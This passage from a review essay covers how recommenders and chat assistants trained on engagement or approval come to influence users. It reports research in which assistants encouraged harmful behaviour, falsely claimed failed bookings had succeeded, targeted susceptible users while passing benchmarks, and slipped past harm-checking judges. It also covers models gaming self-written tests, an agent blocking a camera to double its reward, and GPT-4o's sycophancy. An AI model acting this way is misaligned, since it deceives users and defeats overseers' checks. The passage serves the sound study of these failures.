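Both of Carroll and colleagues' baselines are open to the objection that something always shapes a user's preferences, and every feed affects them. In the gardening example, a feed that alternated between politics and gardening, as a random one would on average, would show politics on five of the ten days. That is enough to raise the user's interest from 4 to 8, though more slowly than the all-politics recommender does. Measured against that baseline, the all-politics recommender has a D of 6 instead of 30, because most of the shift it causes counts as "natural".

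A random feed also shows more posts from people who post more. William Brady, who led the Bluesky study, says a small number of extreme users produce a disproportionate share of toxic posts, and random selection would preserve that imbalance.

Chronological order has similar problems. In the Meta study, it increased the amount of political and untrustworthy content people saw. On X, a chronological feed still reflects the effects of earlier ranking. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end of their experiment, participants who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had never switched. However, this comparison comes from a small subset of participants.

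Carroll and colleagues treat a large distance from the baselines as a reason to investigate. They don't claim that either baseline is ideal, and they combine the two so that a flaw in one matters less. A designer can also use their simulation without a baseline to compare how two recommenders would shift the same users' preferences, much as the field experiments compare two feeds. The designer would still have to decide which result is better, because distance doesn't measure that.

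### Asking what users want to want

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that users should decide which changes to their preferences are acceptable. They criticise the random-feed baseline because it ignores whether people welcome a change. A feed that helps someone enjoy exercise, as they had hoped to, could have the same D as one that draws someone into gambling against their wishes.

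A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may like a film and wish they didn't. People can also want their tastes to change, as when someone who dislikes mushrooms would like to enjoy them. They may care about the cause of a change as well. Someone might welcome a new taste that came from their own exploration but resent the same taste if a company had cultivated it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly separates permissible changes of preference from manipulation, and calls for a new field to study how AI systems change what people prefer.

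*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse about the other political side. A system that learns only from clicks would miss this effect and treat those posts as successes.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how a post would affect a user's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it had inferred that someone loves 1970s musicals, that person could say this was a passing interest.

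One difficulty is that a recommender could also manipulate meta-preferences. In the gardening example, if the user's approval cancelled the penalty for changing their tastes, the recommender could gain 20 by first making them want to care more about politics. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this and say nobody knows how easy it would be. They expect it to be harder than changing an ordinary preference, because meta-preferences are more stable. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a feed could influence that wish over years of use.

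Asking for consent also requires predicting what the user would be consenting to. The learned model in Carroll and colleagues' simulation predicted engagement well but was least reliable at predicting preferences. A single post's effect would usually be too small to ask about, so a practical request would probably cover a whole feed or a period of use. The two proposals could work together, with the simulation flagging large shifts and users saying which ones they want.

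The timing of the request for consent also matters. X lets people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, but in the experiment, people who left the ranked feed still followed the same accounts and held the same political views. A user who withdraws consent by changing a setting may therefore stop further influence without undoing its earlier effects.

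## Training methods that remove the incentive to influence users

Carroll and colleagues' penalty requires designers to estimate how much a recommender changes people's preferences and decide how much change is too much. Designers can instead train the system so that changing people doesn't raise its score. The simplest way is to train it only on immediate results, since a change in someone's tastes usually raises the score later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a routine change to the training method can undo this, even if the objective stays the same.

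### How a short-sighted learner can come to invest in the future

A program that predicts users' clicks can become more accurate by modeling users better or by making them easier to predict. In the second case, the program changes its own future inputs, which Krueger and colleagues call *auto-induced distributional shift*. They call an incentive to do this *hidden* if the program behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and *revealed* if the program would learn to act on it with enough training.

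They tested for hidden incentives with a tiny game based on the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its present move and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the present reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1, much as showing a user politics today can raise engagement tomorrow. Despite its name, cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here, because it stands for changing the world now to get more reward later. A learner trained only on its present reward should always defect, which gives it −½ per round, although always cooperating would give it 0.

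Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still adjusted only to its present reward, but large populations often ended up cooperating. A learner that has been cooperating gets 0 per round and one that has been defecting gets −½, so the loop tends to copy the cooperator. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed did best last month is manually doing a similar kind of selection.

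Cooperation appeared even when the loop made copies after every round, so the loop's longer time span can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues found another cause when they tested a short-sighted learner with no outer loop, which estimated each move's value by averaging the rewards it had received for that move. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point that the researchers chose to make this possible. Such a learner tends to repeat its last move, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation, with a reward of 0, and most of its defection follows defection, with a reward of −½. Defecting may then look no better than cooperating, because the learner's current move is evidence of its previous one. This resembles the error of the driving models that treated a completed merge as evidence that the other driver had braked.

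### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, places each learner in a separate copy of the environment and moves it to the next copy after every round. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so it no longer outperforms the others. In the simple tests, swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

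Swapping did not work in the researchers' simulated news recommender. Twenty recommenders each served a population with ten types of user and chose among ten types of article. Seeing an article always increased a user's interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones. Accuracy improved sooner than without the loop, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained with the loop changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers had designed the simulated users to change in these ways, so the result shows only that a training method can amplify such changes.

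The twenty populations started out identical but diverged, so moving a recommender from one to another changed its audience. When the outer loop was running, swapping recommenders in this way had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed. In a later test with the same simulation, swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first but eventually increased it, apparently because it made the recommenders more accurate.

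### Cutting the path through the person

That later test comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, who remove the incentive from the objective itself. They start from a graph of what affects what. For a feed, it has two routes:

posts shown → user's preferences → engagement

posts shown → engagement

The lower route is the ordinary effect of showing people posts they already like. The upper route gives the system an incentive to change the user. The researchers call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by changing it deliberately. Their example is a person's political beliefs.

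An ordinary planner scores an action a by U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is the state the person will be in after that action. The *path-specific objective* scores it by

U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action that the designers choose. The calculation uses the real posts, but pairs them with the person as they would have been under the default. No choice of a can change Z(ā), so changing the person can't raise the score. It doesn't lower the score either, which is how this method differs from an induced-change penalty.

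Here are the ten-day scores for two feeds in the earlier example, where gardening earns 5 a day and politics starts at 4 and climbs to 8:

| Feed | Ordinary objective | Path cut, default is all gardening | Path cut, default alternates politics and gardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gardening | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All politics | 70 | 40 | 64 |

With gardening as the default, the user's interest in politics stays at 4 in the calculation, so ten days of politics score 40 and the system shows gardening. Subtracting all of Carroll and colleagues' distance measure from the ordinary score would also give 40. If the default is instead an alternating feed, which would itself raise the user's interest to 8, politics scores 64 and the system shows it every day. The system then changes the user even though it still has no incentive to, because the designers chose a default in which the user comes to like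 politics.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to set the default: simulate a trusted policy, write a rule for how people usually change, or hold the person's present state fixed. The system still responds if the person changes for reasons other than its own actions. In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent trained with the person's position held fixed takes the long path, but if the person has ended up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

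The researchers also tried all three defaults in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Each slowed the drift in users' interests by a similar amount, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. None stopped the drift, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

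Training a system only on immediate results can make it useless for tasks that take several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, propose adding foresight through an overseer. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training rule is

choose a to maximise immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect the action to be later, before seeing any results. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards steps that the overseer doesn't understand, as long as they lead to high rewards later.

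The researchers compared the two kinds of training on three tasks in which an early step could corrupt a later reward. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. With MONA, it scored lower in training, but its code did better on thorough tests withheld from it.

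In another task, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions didn't change when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality.

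None of these tests involved influencing a person, but a variation on the loan task came close to it. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run. A separate model with fixed behaviour read the summary and made the decision, and approval depended on the result. Even under MONA, the model in training learned to steer that decision-maker through the tone of its summaries. Approval therefore has to depend on how good a step looks in advance rather than on what it achieves.

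A forecast can also bring the incentive back. Suppose a feed's overseer approves today's posts based on the engagement they are forecast to bring over the next nine days. Politics then scores 4 + 66 and gardening 5 + 45, the same totals as under the ordinary objective. To avoid this, the overseer would have to judge whether the posts are good for the user. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say MONA can't prevent flattery within a single answer, because the system still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because it may reduce performance and developers could still hope to catch most cheating by monitoring.

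The third task was a small grid world in which an agent could block a camera and then collect a reward twice. Using data released by the DeepMind team, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA with perfect approval. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, and ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

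### Influence that remains without the incentive

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, even a recommender trained only for immediate engagement shifted users' preferences. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) studies a common kind of recommender whose recommendations change users' preferences. The recommender models those preferences as fixed, so it can't plan for the change.

In the gardening example, this can happen with the path cut. Suppose the feed each day treats the user's present tastes as fixed, and normally shows gardening. If it shows politics twice by chance, the user's interest in politics rises from 4 to 6, above the 5 for gardening. The feed then shows politics every day, and the user's interest in it rises to 8.

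Sometimes the influence is more systematic. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) criticises the idea that removing this kind of incentive makes a system safe. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept the problem and give the example of a user for whom the most interesting posts are also the ones that would radicalise them. A system that scores posts by the user's existing opinions would still choose those posts, because they interest the user most even before any change in opinion.

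The method also depends on the graph. If designers cut the route through political interest but overlook one through loneliness, the system can still gain by making people lonelier. Designers also have to observe at least part of the state they want to protect, and preferences and beliefs are hard to observe. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't establish the scores. An experiment that shows people a week of politics can't reveal how they would have responded to that week if their tastes had meanwhile developed as they would have under gardening. Designers need a simulation or further assumptions to estimate that.

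### The merge with the path cut

In the merge example, the corresponding route runs from the car's movement, through the driver's braking, to the car's progress. To cut this route, designers have to choose a default response for the driver. If the default is to keep going, the car has to plan as if the driver won't respond, so it waits and may freeze in dense traffic. It could still use a gap that a driver had opened for some other reason, as the ice-cream agent used the empty path, but it could not plan to create one.

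If the car assumes by default that the other driver will brake, it cuts in without considering how that driver will really respond. This could cause a crash, whereas a wrong default in a recommender feed distorts what people see.

The method therefore suits systems that can do their job without causing the change that training does not reward. A feed can show gardening posts to someone who already likes gardening, but merging into a full lane consists largely of getting another driver to make room.

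A designer might remove only the incentive to change how drivers respond over time. In a planner with Sagheb and colleagues' fast and slow variables, the slow variable tracks how drivers' responses change with experience. The planner could hold that variable at a default while still relying on drivers to brake in the present encounter. It would then have no incentive to keep drivers confused about the car, but also none to avoid merges that make drivers more aggressive over time.

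### Aimed and unaimed influence

Defenders of these methods argue that influence is more dangerous when a system selects its actions for their effect on people, though they don't claim that the methods eliminate influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a delicate state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. An optimiser with an incentive to influence the state will search for those places, while one without it applies pressure only by accident. Under the formal definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a system can intend an effect only if a path runs from its decision through that effect to its objective, so cutting every such path removes the intention.

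Krueger and colleagues add that removing the incentive to change people is often better than rewarding a system for keeping them the same. Good arguments and evidence change people's minds, so a system rewarded for preventing change would have an incentive to withhold both.

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender with the long-term incentive moved preferences further, which supports the comparison. But whether unaimed influence is safe depends on what the researchers call *stability*, which means that actions not chosen for their effect on the person are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, but they also say that stability is hard to prove, and the users in their own news simulation didn't have it.

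The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt that these methods would work with real users. The code released later scores posts by predicted immediate reactions. If the ranked feed already did this during the experiment, it changed political views without any incentive to do so, and training it not to gain from changing users' opinions might not have prevented that.

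## Chat assistants trained on user approval

An assistant rewarded for user approval can increase its reward by giving a better answer or a worse one that the user likes more. Flattery can therefore increase its reward within a single conversation, even if the assistant is trained only on immediate results.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on ratings from simulated users. These assistants are like a car that learns how drivers respond, except that nobody gave the assistants a model of the user.

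### Training on simulated ratings

Companies have practical reasons to train on their users' ratings. Users provide them for free, whereas paid raters cost money, and an assistant that pleases its users brings them back. Users mostly give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one reply, without comparing it to another, so the researchers used a training method that can learn from such single verdicts:

1. The current assistant talks to many simulated users, who rate its replies.
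2. The researchers pick out the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings.
3. Training makes replies like the good ones more probable and replies like the bad ones less probable.
4. The new assistant goes back to step 1, until the ratings stop improving.

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and wrote the 128,000 opening situations, which covered four everyday uses. Each conversation lasted one or two exchanges.

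| Use | What simulated users rated highly | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, and sometimes explain how |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | Claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
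| Deciding whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The conversation after they had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them tried it |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

Before this training, the assistant behaved acceptably in nearly all the conversations, except for some about risky decisions. The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

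Because the researchers had set up the ratings so that harmful replies would score well, it isn't surprising that training eventually produced them. They concede that the risky-decision users, who enjoyed whatever they tried, were unrealistic. It is more surprising that the earlier safety training failed so quickly, since the method explores only by random variation in the assistant's replies. Williams and colleagues also cite some evidence from real people, a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which assistants trained on human judgements became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

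### Picking out the susceptible two per cent

Most people seeking help with a drug habit would probably not reward an assistant for encouraging it, but training on user ratings can still favor an assistant that encourages only the few who would. Suppose that independent users score sensible advice 1 and encouragement −1, and that susceptible users do the reverse. If 2% of users are susceptible, an assistant that always gives sensible advice averages 0.96, and one that always encourages the habit averages −0.96. An assistant that can tell the two kinds of user apart and gives each the response they prefer averages 1. The extra 0.04 is small, but the ratings include no penalty for encouraging susceptible users.

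The researchers tested this in the conversations about personal problems. They gave susceptible users a background suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and gave the others one suggesting independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while advising everyone else sensibly. In two conversations that differed only in the user's character traits, it gave opposite advice. The result also held when the backgrounds did not describe susceptible users as gullible, so the assistant can apparently learn from any cue that correlates with the ratings.

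The majority protects the minority only if everyone gets the same reply. An assistant that adapts to each user removes that protection, much as the simulated car that estimated drivers' selfishness waited for the selfish drivers and turned in front of the altruistic one. For this reason, Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users. An assistant usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users describe their own lives in the conversation, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations has even more information about them.

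The targeting also hid the problem from standard tests, because benchmark questions contain none of the cues that set off the behaviour. Assistants trained with only susceptible users often scored no worse than before on public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't differ from the original model's.

### Safety data and vetoes

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data, harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems fell only a little. But the assistant's benchmark scores improved, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

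They then had a second language model judge each conversation and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale and a version that trained the assistant against the vetoed replies. Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The judge was checking for harm, and a remark about the weather looks harmless. This is model exploitation again, with the judge's criterion for harm as the flawed model. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the judge removed most of the harmful replies, but the assistant still learned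 harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that were left.

The veto models were small by current standards, and better ones would presumably catch more. But a veto model given only the conversation can't check whether a booking went through or what happened to the user afterwards, and the ratings may depend on both.

### A model of the user with no separate function

The Berkeley car's response model, g, was a distinct part of its program, so engineers could inspect or replace it. The assistant has no corresponding part. Training produced a single network that turns a conversation into a reply, and anything it learned about how different users respond is mixed in with everything else it learned. The network may have learned only to reply in a certain way when certain cues appear, because training favoured doing so, without predicting anyone's reaction.

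A model restriction therefore has nothing to restrict. Designers could make targeting harder by limiting what the assistant learns about its users, but to advise users well, it needs to know whether they are in a crisis.

Another possibility is to read the assistant's reasoning. The researchers let a trained assistant write private notes before replying, and gave it the same user with and without the traits of a susceptible person. In its notes on the susceptible version, the assistant nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even where this meant misreading the user's situation. In some notes, it discussed manipulating or deceiving the user for the user's benefit. These notes don't establish that the assistant has a response model, because it had not written notes during training, and other research has found that such notes don't always reflect how a model reaches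 its answer. The cues could have already determined the reply, and the notes could be excuses for it.

The reward model, also called a preference model, is a separate component that researchers can test directly. But it predicts how a typical rater would judge a response, so testing it can't show what the finished assistant has learned about a particular kind of user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

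OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Sycophancy* is the usual term for such excessive agreement and flattery. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

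OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's written rules. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the totals are

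frank: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer scores higher overall once w exceeds 0.5. The primary signal still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin, but that margin is no longer enough to put it ahead.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company published no experiment that separated their effects, but it said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

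User approval also affected OpenAI's decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions. Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of outer loop, which could favour flattering models even if the training ignored ratings.

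A few days earlier, in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would discourage advice that people come to regret. But long-term measures can also bring back the incentive that short-sighted training removes. A user who has come to rely on an assistant for every decision may be very satisfied with it, and training on that satisfaction would reward the reliance.

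### What flattery does to people's judgement

Researchers designed the simulated users in the 2024 experiment to reward flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with people and found that the models approved of users' past or planned actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o and some from the Llama 3 family, so these figures describe an earlier generation of assistants.

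In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Half the assistants flattered people about as much as commercial ones did, and the other half didn't flatter them. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to a flattering assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute.

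Telling people that a reply came from an AI system made no detectable difference, and neither did making its style warmer or colder. Labeling the assistant as AI would therefore probably not protect its users. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

These experiments compared a flattering assistant with one that didn't flatter, rather than with no advice. In the imagined disputes, the assistant that didn't flatter told people they had been wrong, as the forum's readers had. That criticism could have made people more willing to apologise, which would explain some of the difference. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation.

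*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same work, found in both of its experiments that people rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Because real people, on average, reward flattery a little, training on their ratings would favour it. The word "dependence" in the title is too strong for this evidence, which is only people's stated willingness to return after one conversation.

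These results also don't show that training on approval caused the 11 models to flatter users. Language models learn from human writing before anybody rates their answers, and Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from the later training.

### Ratings in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, language models graded the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones. The grades covered an assistant's potential to distort what a user believes, substitute its moral judgements for the user's, and take over decisions that depend on the user's values. The researchers call all three *disempowerment potential* because a transcript seldom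 shows whether the harm occurred.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. When assistants risked distorting someone's beliefs, they usually did so by agreeing with what the person already thought, for example that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. They invented false information much less often.

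The researchers also graded over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In every subject area, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some transcripts showed that harm had actually happened. In these, users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated the conversation better than average. Users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and immediately regretting it, gave ratings well below average.

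Users therefore seem to give harmful responses low ratings when they notice the harm and high ratings when they don't. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to avoid advice that people regret before the conversation ends, but not to correct a delusion. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the ratings favour covert influence.

This evidence is observational. Only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker reply. The proportion of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed or whether different people were leaving ratings and confiding more in the assistant.

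Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This supports the same conclusion as the ratings, but there are very few such cases, and companion apps may also attract lonelier users than other chatbots do.

### Persuasion on request

Flattery mostly confirms what people already think, so an assistant can flatter them without being able to change their minds. Research on persuasion instead measures how far a model can change people's views when someone instructs it to.

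*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy questions. The researchers told several leading models to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped to choose the topics, had been paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. Participants were not told whether they were chatting with a model or a human. Those who chatted by text with a model moved about 13 points towards its side on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for those who chatted with a debater.

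The models' advantage appears to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When held to the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had been coached on how the AI argued. People whose partner made more false claims were barely more likely to feel lied to (r = 0.05).

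In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a model gave 21 pence more and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted everyone again. Among those who replied, the models' effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. When people received another £1, their earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

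#### How approval could lead to persuasion

The models in these experiments were following instructions and weren't rewarded for being liked. The experiments show that a model has the skill, but the worry is that training on approval might lead it to use that skill unasked. This would happen where a user's rating depends on what the user comes to believe or do. With the simulated booking assistant, for example, a user who decides not to travel doesn't mind that the booking failed. If a user wants to hear that they are right, the assistant can get approval by agreeing and doesn't need to persuade them.

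People don't seem to mind being persuaded. In the donation experiment, participants found the model more enjoyable and more empathetic than the human fundraisers, so training on ratings might not discourage persuasion. But the fundraisers were slower than the model, and the experiment doesn't show how people would rate a persuasive assistant against a neutral one.

#### Lasting effects

The follow-up is the best evidence here on how long an assistant's influence lasts, and suggests that one conversation changes most people's views only slightly in the long run. But people return to their assistants, and Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. The experiments on flattery had no reported follow-up months later, and the analysis of Claude conversations examined each one separately.

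Williams and colleagues called what their assistants learned *feedback gaming*, to distinguish it from changing what users value. The booking user still wanted a ticket at the end, and the assistant exploited the user's inability to see the error. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where slower influence might be rewarded, but the training was too unstable for them to conclude much. Their results therefore show an assistant learning to exploit how people rate it. Showing a preference shift like the one Carroll and colleagues simulated for recommenders would need a longer experiment.

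### One signal among many

GPT-4o became flattering even though user ratings were not its only reward signal. The 2024 experiment was simpler because approval was the only reward. Companies can reply that no major assistant learns from user ratings alone, and OpenAI's list of reward signals supports this. How well the other signals protect against flattery depends on their weights and on whether they still score the frank answer higher in conversations where users prefer flattery.

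The companies can also say that their methods have changed since. Sharma and colleagues partly agree, reporting in January 2026 that training has gone well beyond human feedback and often includes examples that models generate from written principles. But they also write that human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training", the stage that turns a language model into an assistant.

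They tested one product of that feedback, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering replies, such as a request to confirm a dubious belief, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among those selected hardly changed as the sets grew, which suggests that the model, on the whole, neither favoured nor penalised them.

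This result is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, so training a preference model for honesty and harmlessness may cancel much of the pull towards flattery. But it doesn't actively discourage flattery. Any resistance to flattery would have to come from another part of the training, which the test didn't cover. The prompts were also artificial, and the result applies to only one company's preference model.

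In May 2025, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when users liked the model. Such tests should catch another update that flatters everybody, but they could miss an assistant that flatters one user in fifty, as the public benchmarks did in the 2024 experiment. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the assistant's replies to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which contain the cues. Outside researchers usually can't do this, because only the company has those conversations.

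## Objectives that protect people's options

An assistant trained on approval does better if it learns what its users like to hear, and the Berkeley car did better because it could predict when drivers would brake. Some researchers have instead tried rewarding machines for a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much that person's choices can determine what happens next. A machine with this objective still affects people, but it is rewarded for leaving them more options, whichever ones they choose.

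### Counting options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, borrowing it from the theory of communication. They treated an action as a message sent and the resulting state of the world as the message received. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the actions can carry about that state:

empowerment = max [H(resulting state) − H(resulting state | actions)]

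H is entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that the Berkeley group used when its car probed drivers. The maximum is over all the probabilities the person might give to their possible actions. The first term grows with the variety of outcomes, and the second subtracts any variety that comes from chance instead of the person's choice.

In a deterministic world the second term is zero, because the actions determine the outcome. The first term is largest when all k reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ k. If a driver has a truck on one side, a barrier on the other and a car cutting in ahead, and braking is the only safe manoeuvre, the driver has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A driver who can safely brake, keep going, move left or move right has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Manoeuvres that lead to the same state count once.

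The figure is lower when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a driver can choose between two manoeuvres, but 11% of the time ice turns the chosen one into the other. Both outcomes are still possible, but the figure drops from 1 bit to about 0.5.

The example counts only safe manoeuvres, but the formula doesn't distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, so hitting the barrier also counts as a distinct state. Looking further ahead partly corrects this, because a wrecked car can't reach any other states. The designer still has to choose how far ahead to look and which differences between states matter.

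*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) describes a machine that maximises its own empowerment by moving towards states from which it can reach the most other states. An assistant maximises the person's empowerment instead.

### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants with the reward

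ordinary reward + c × person's empowerment

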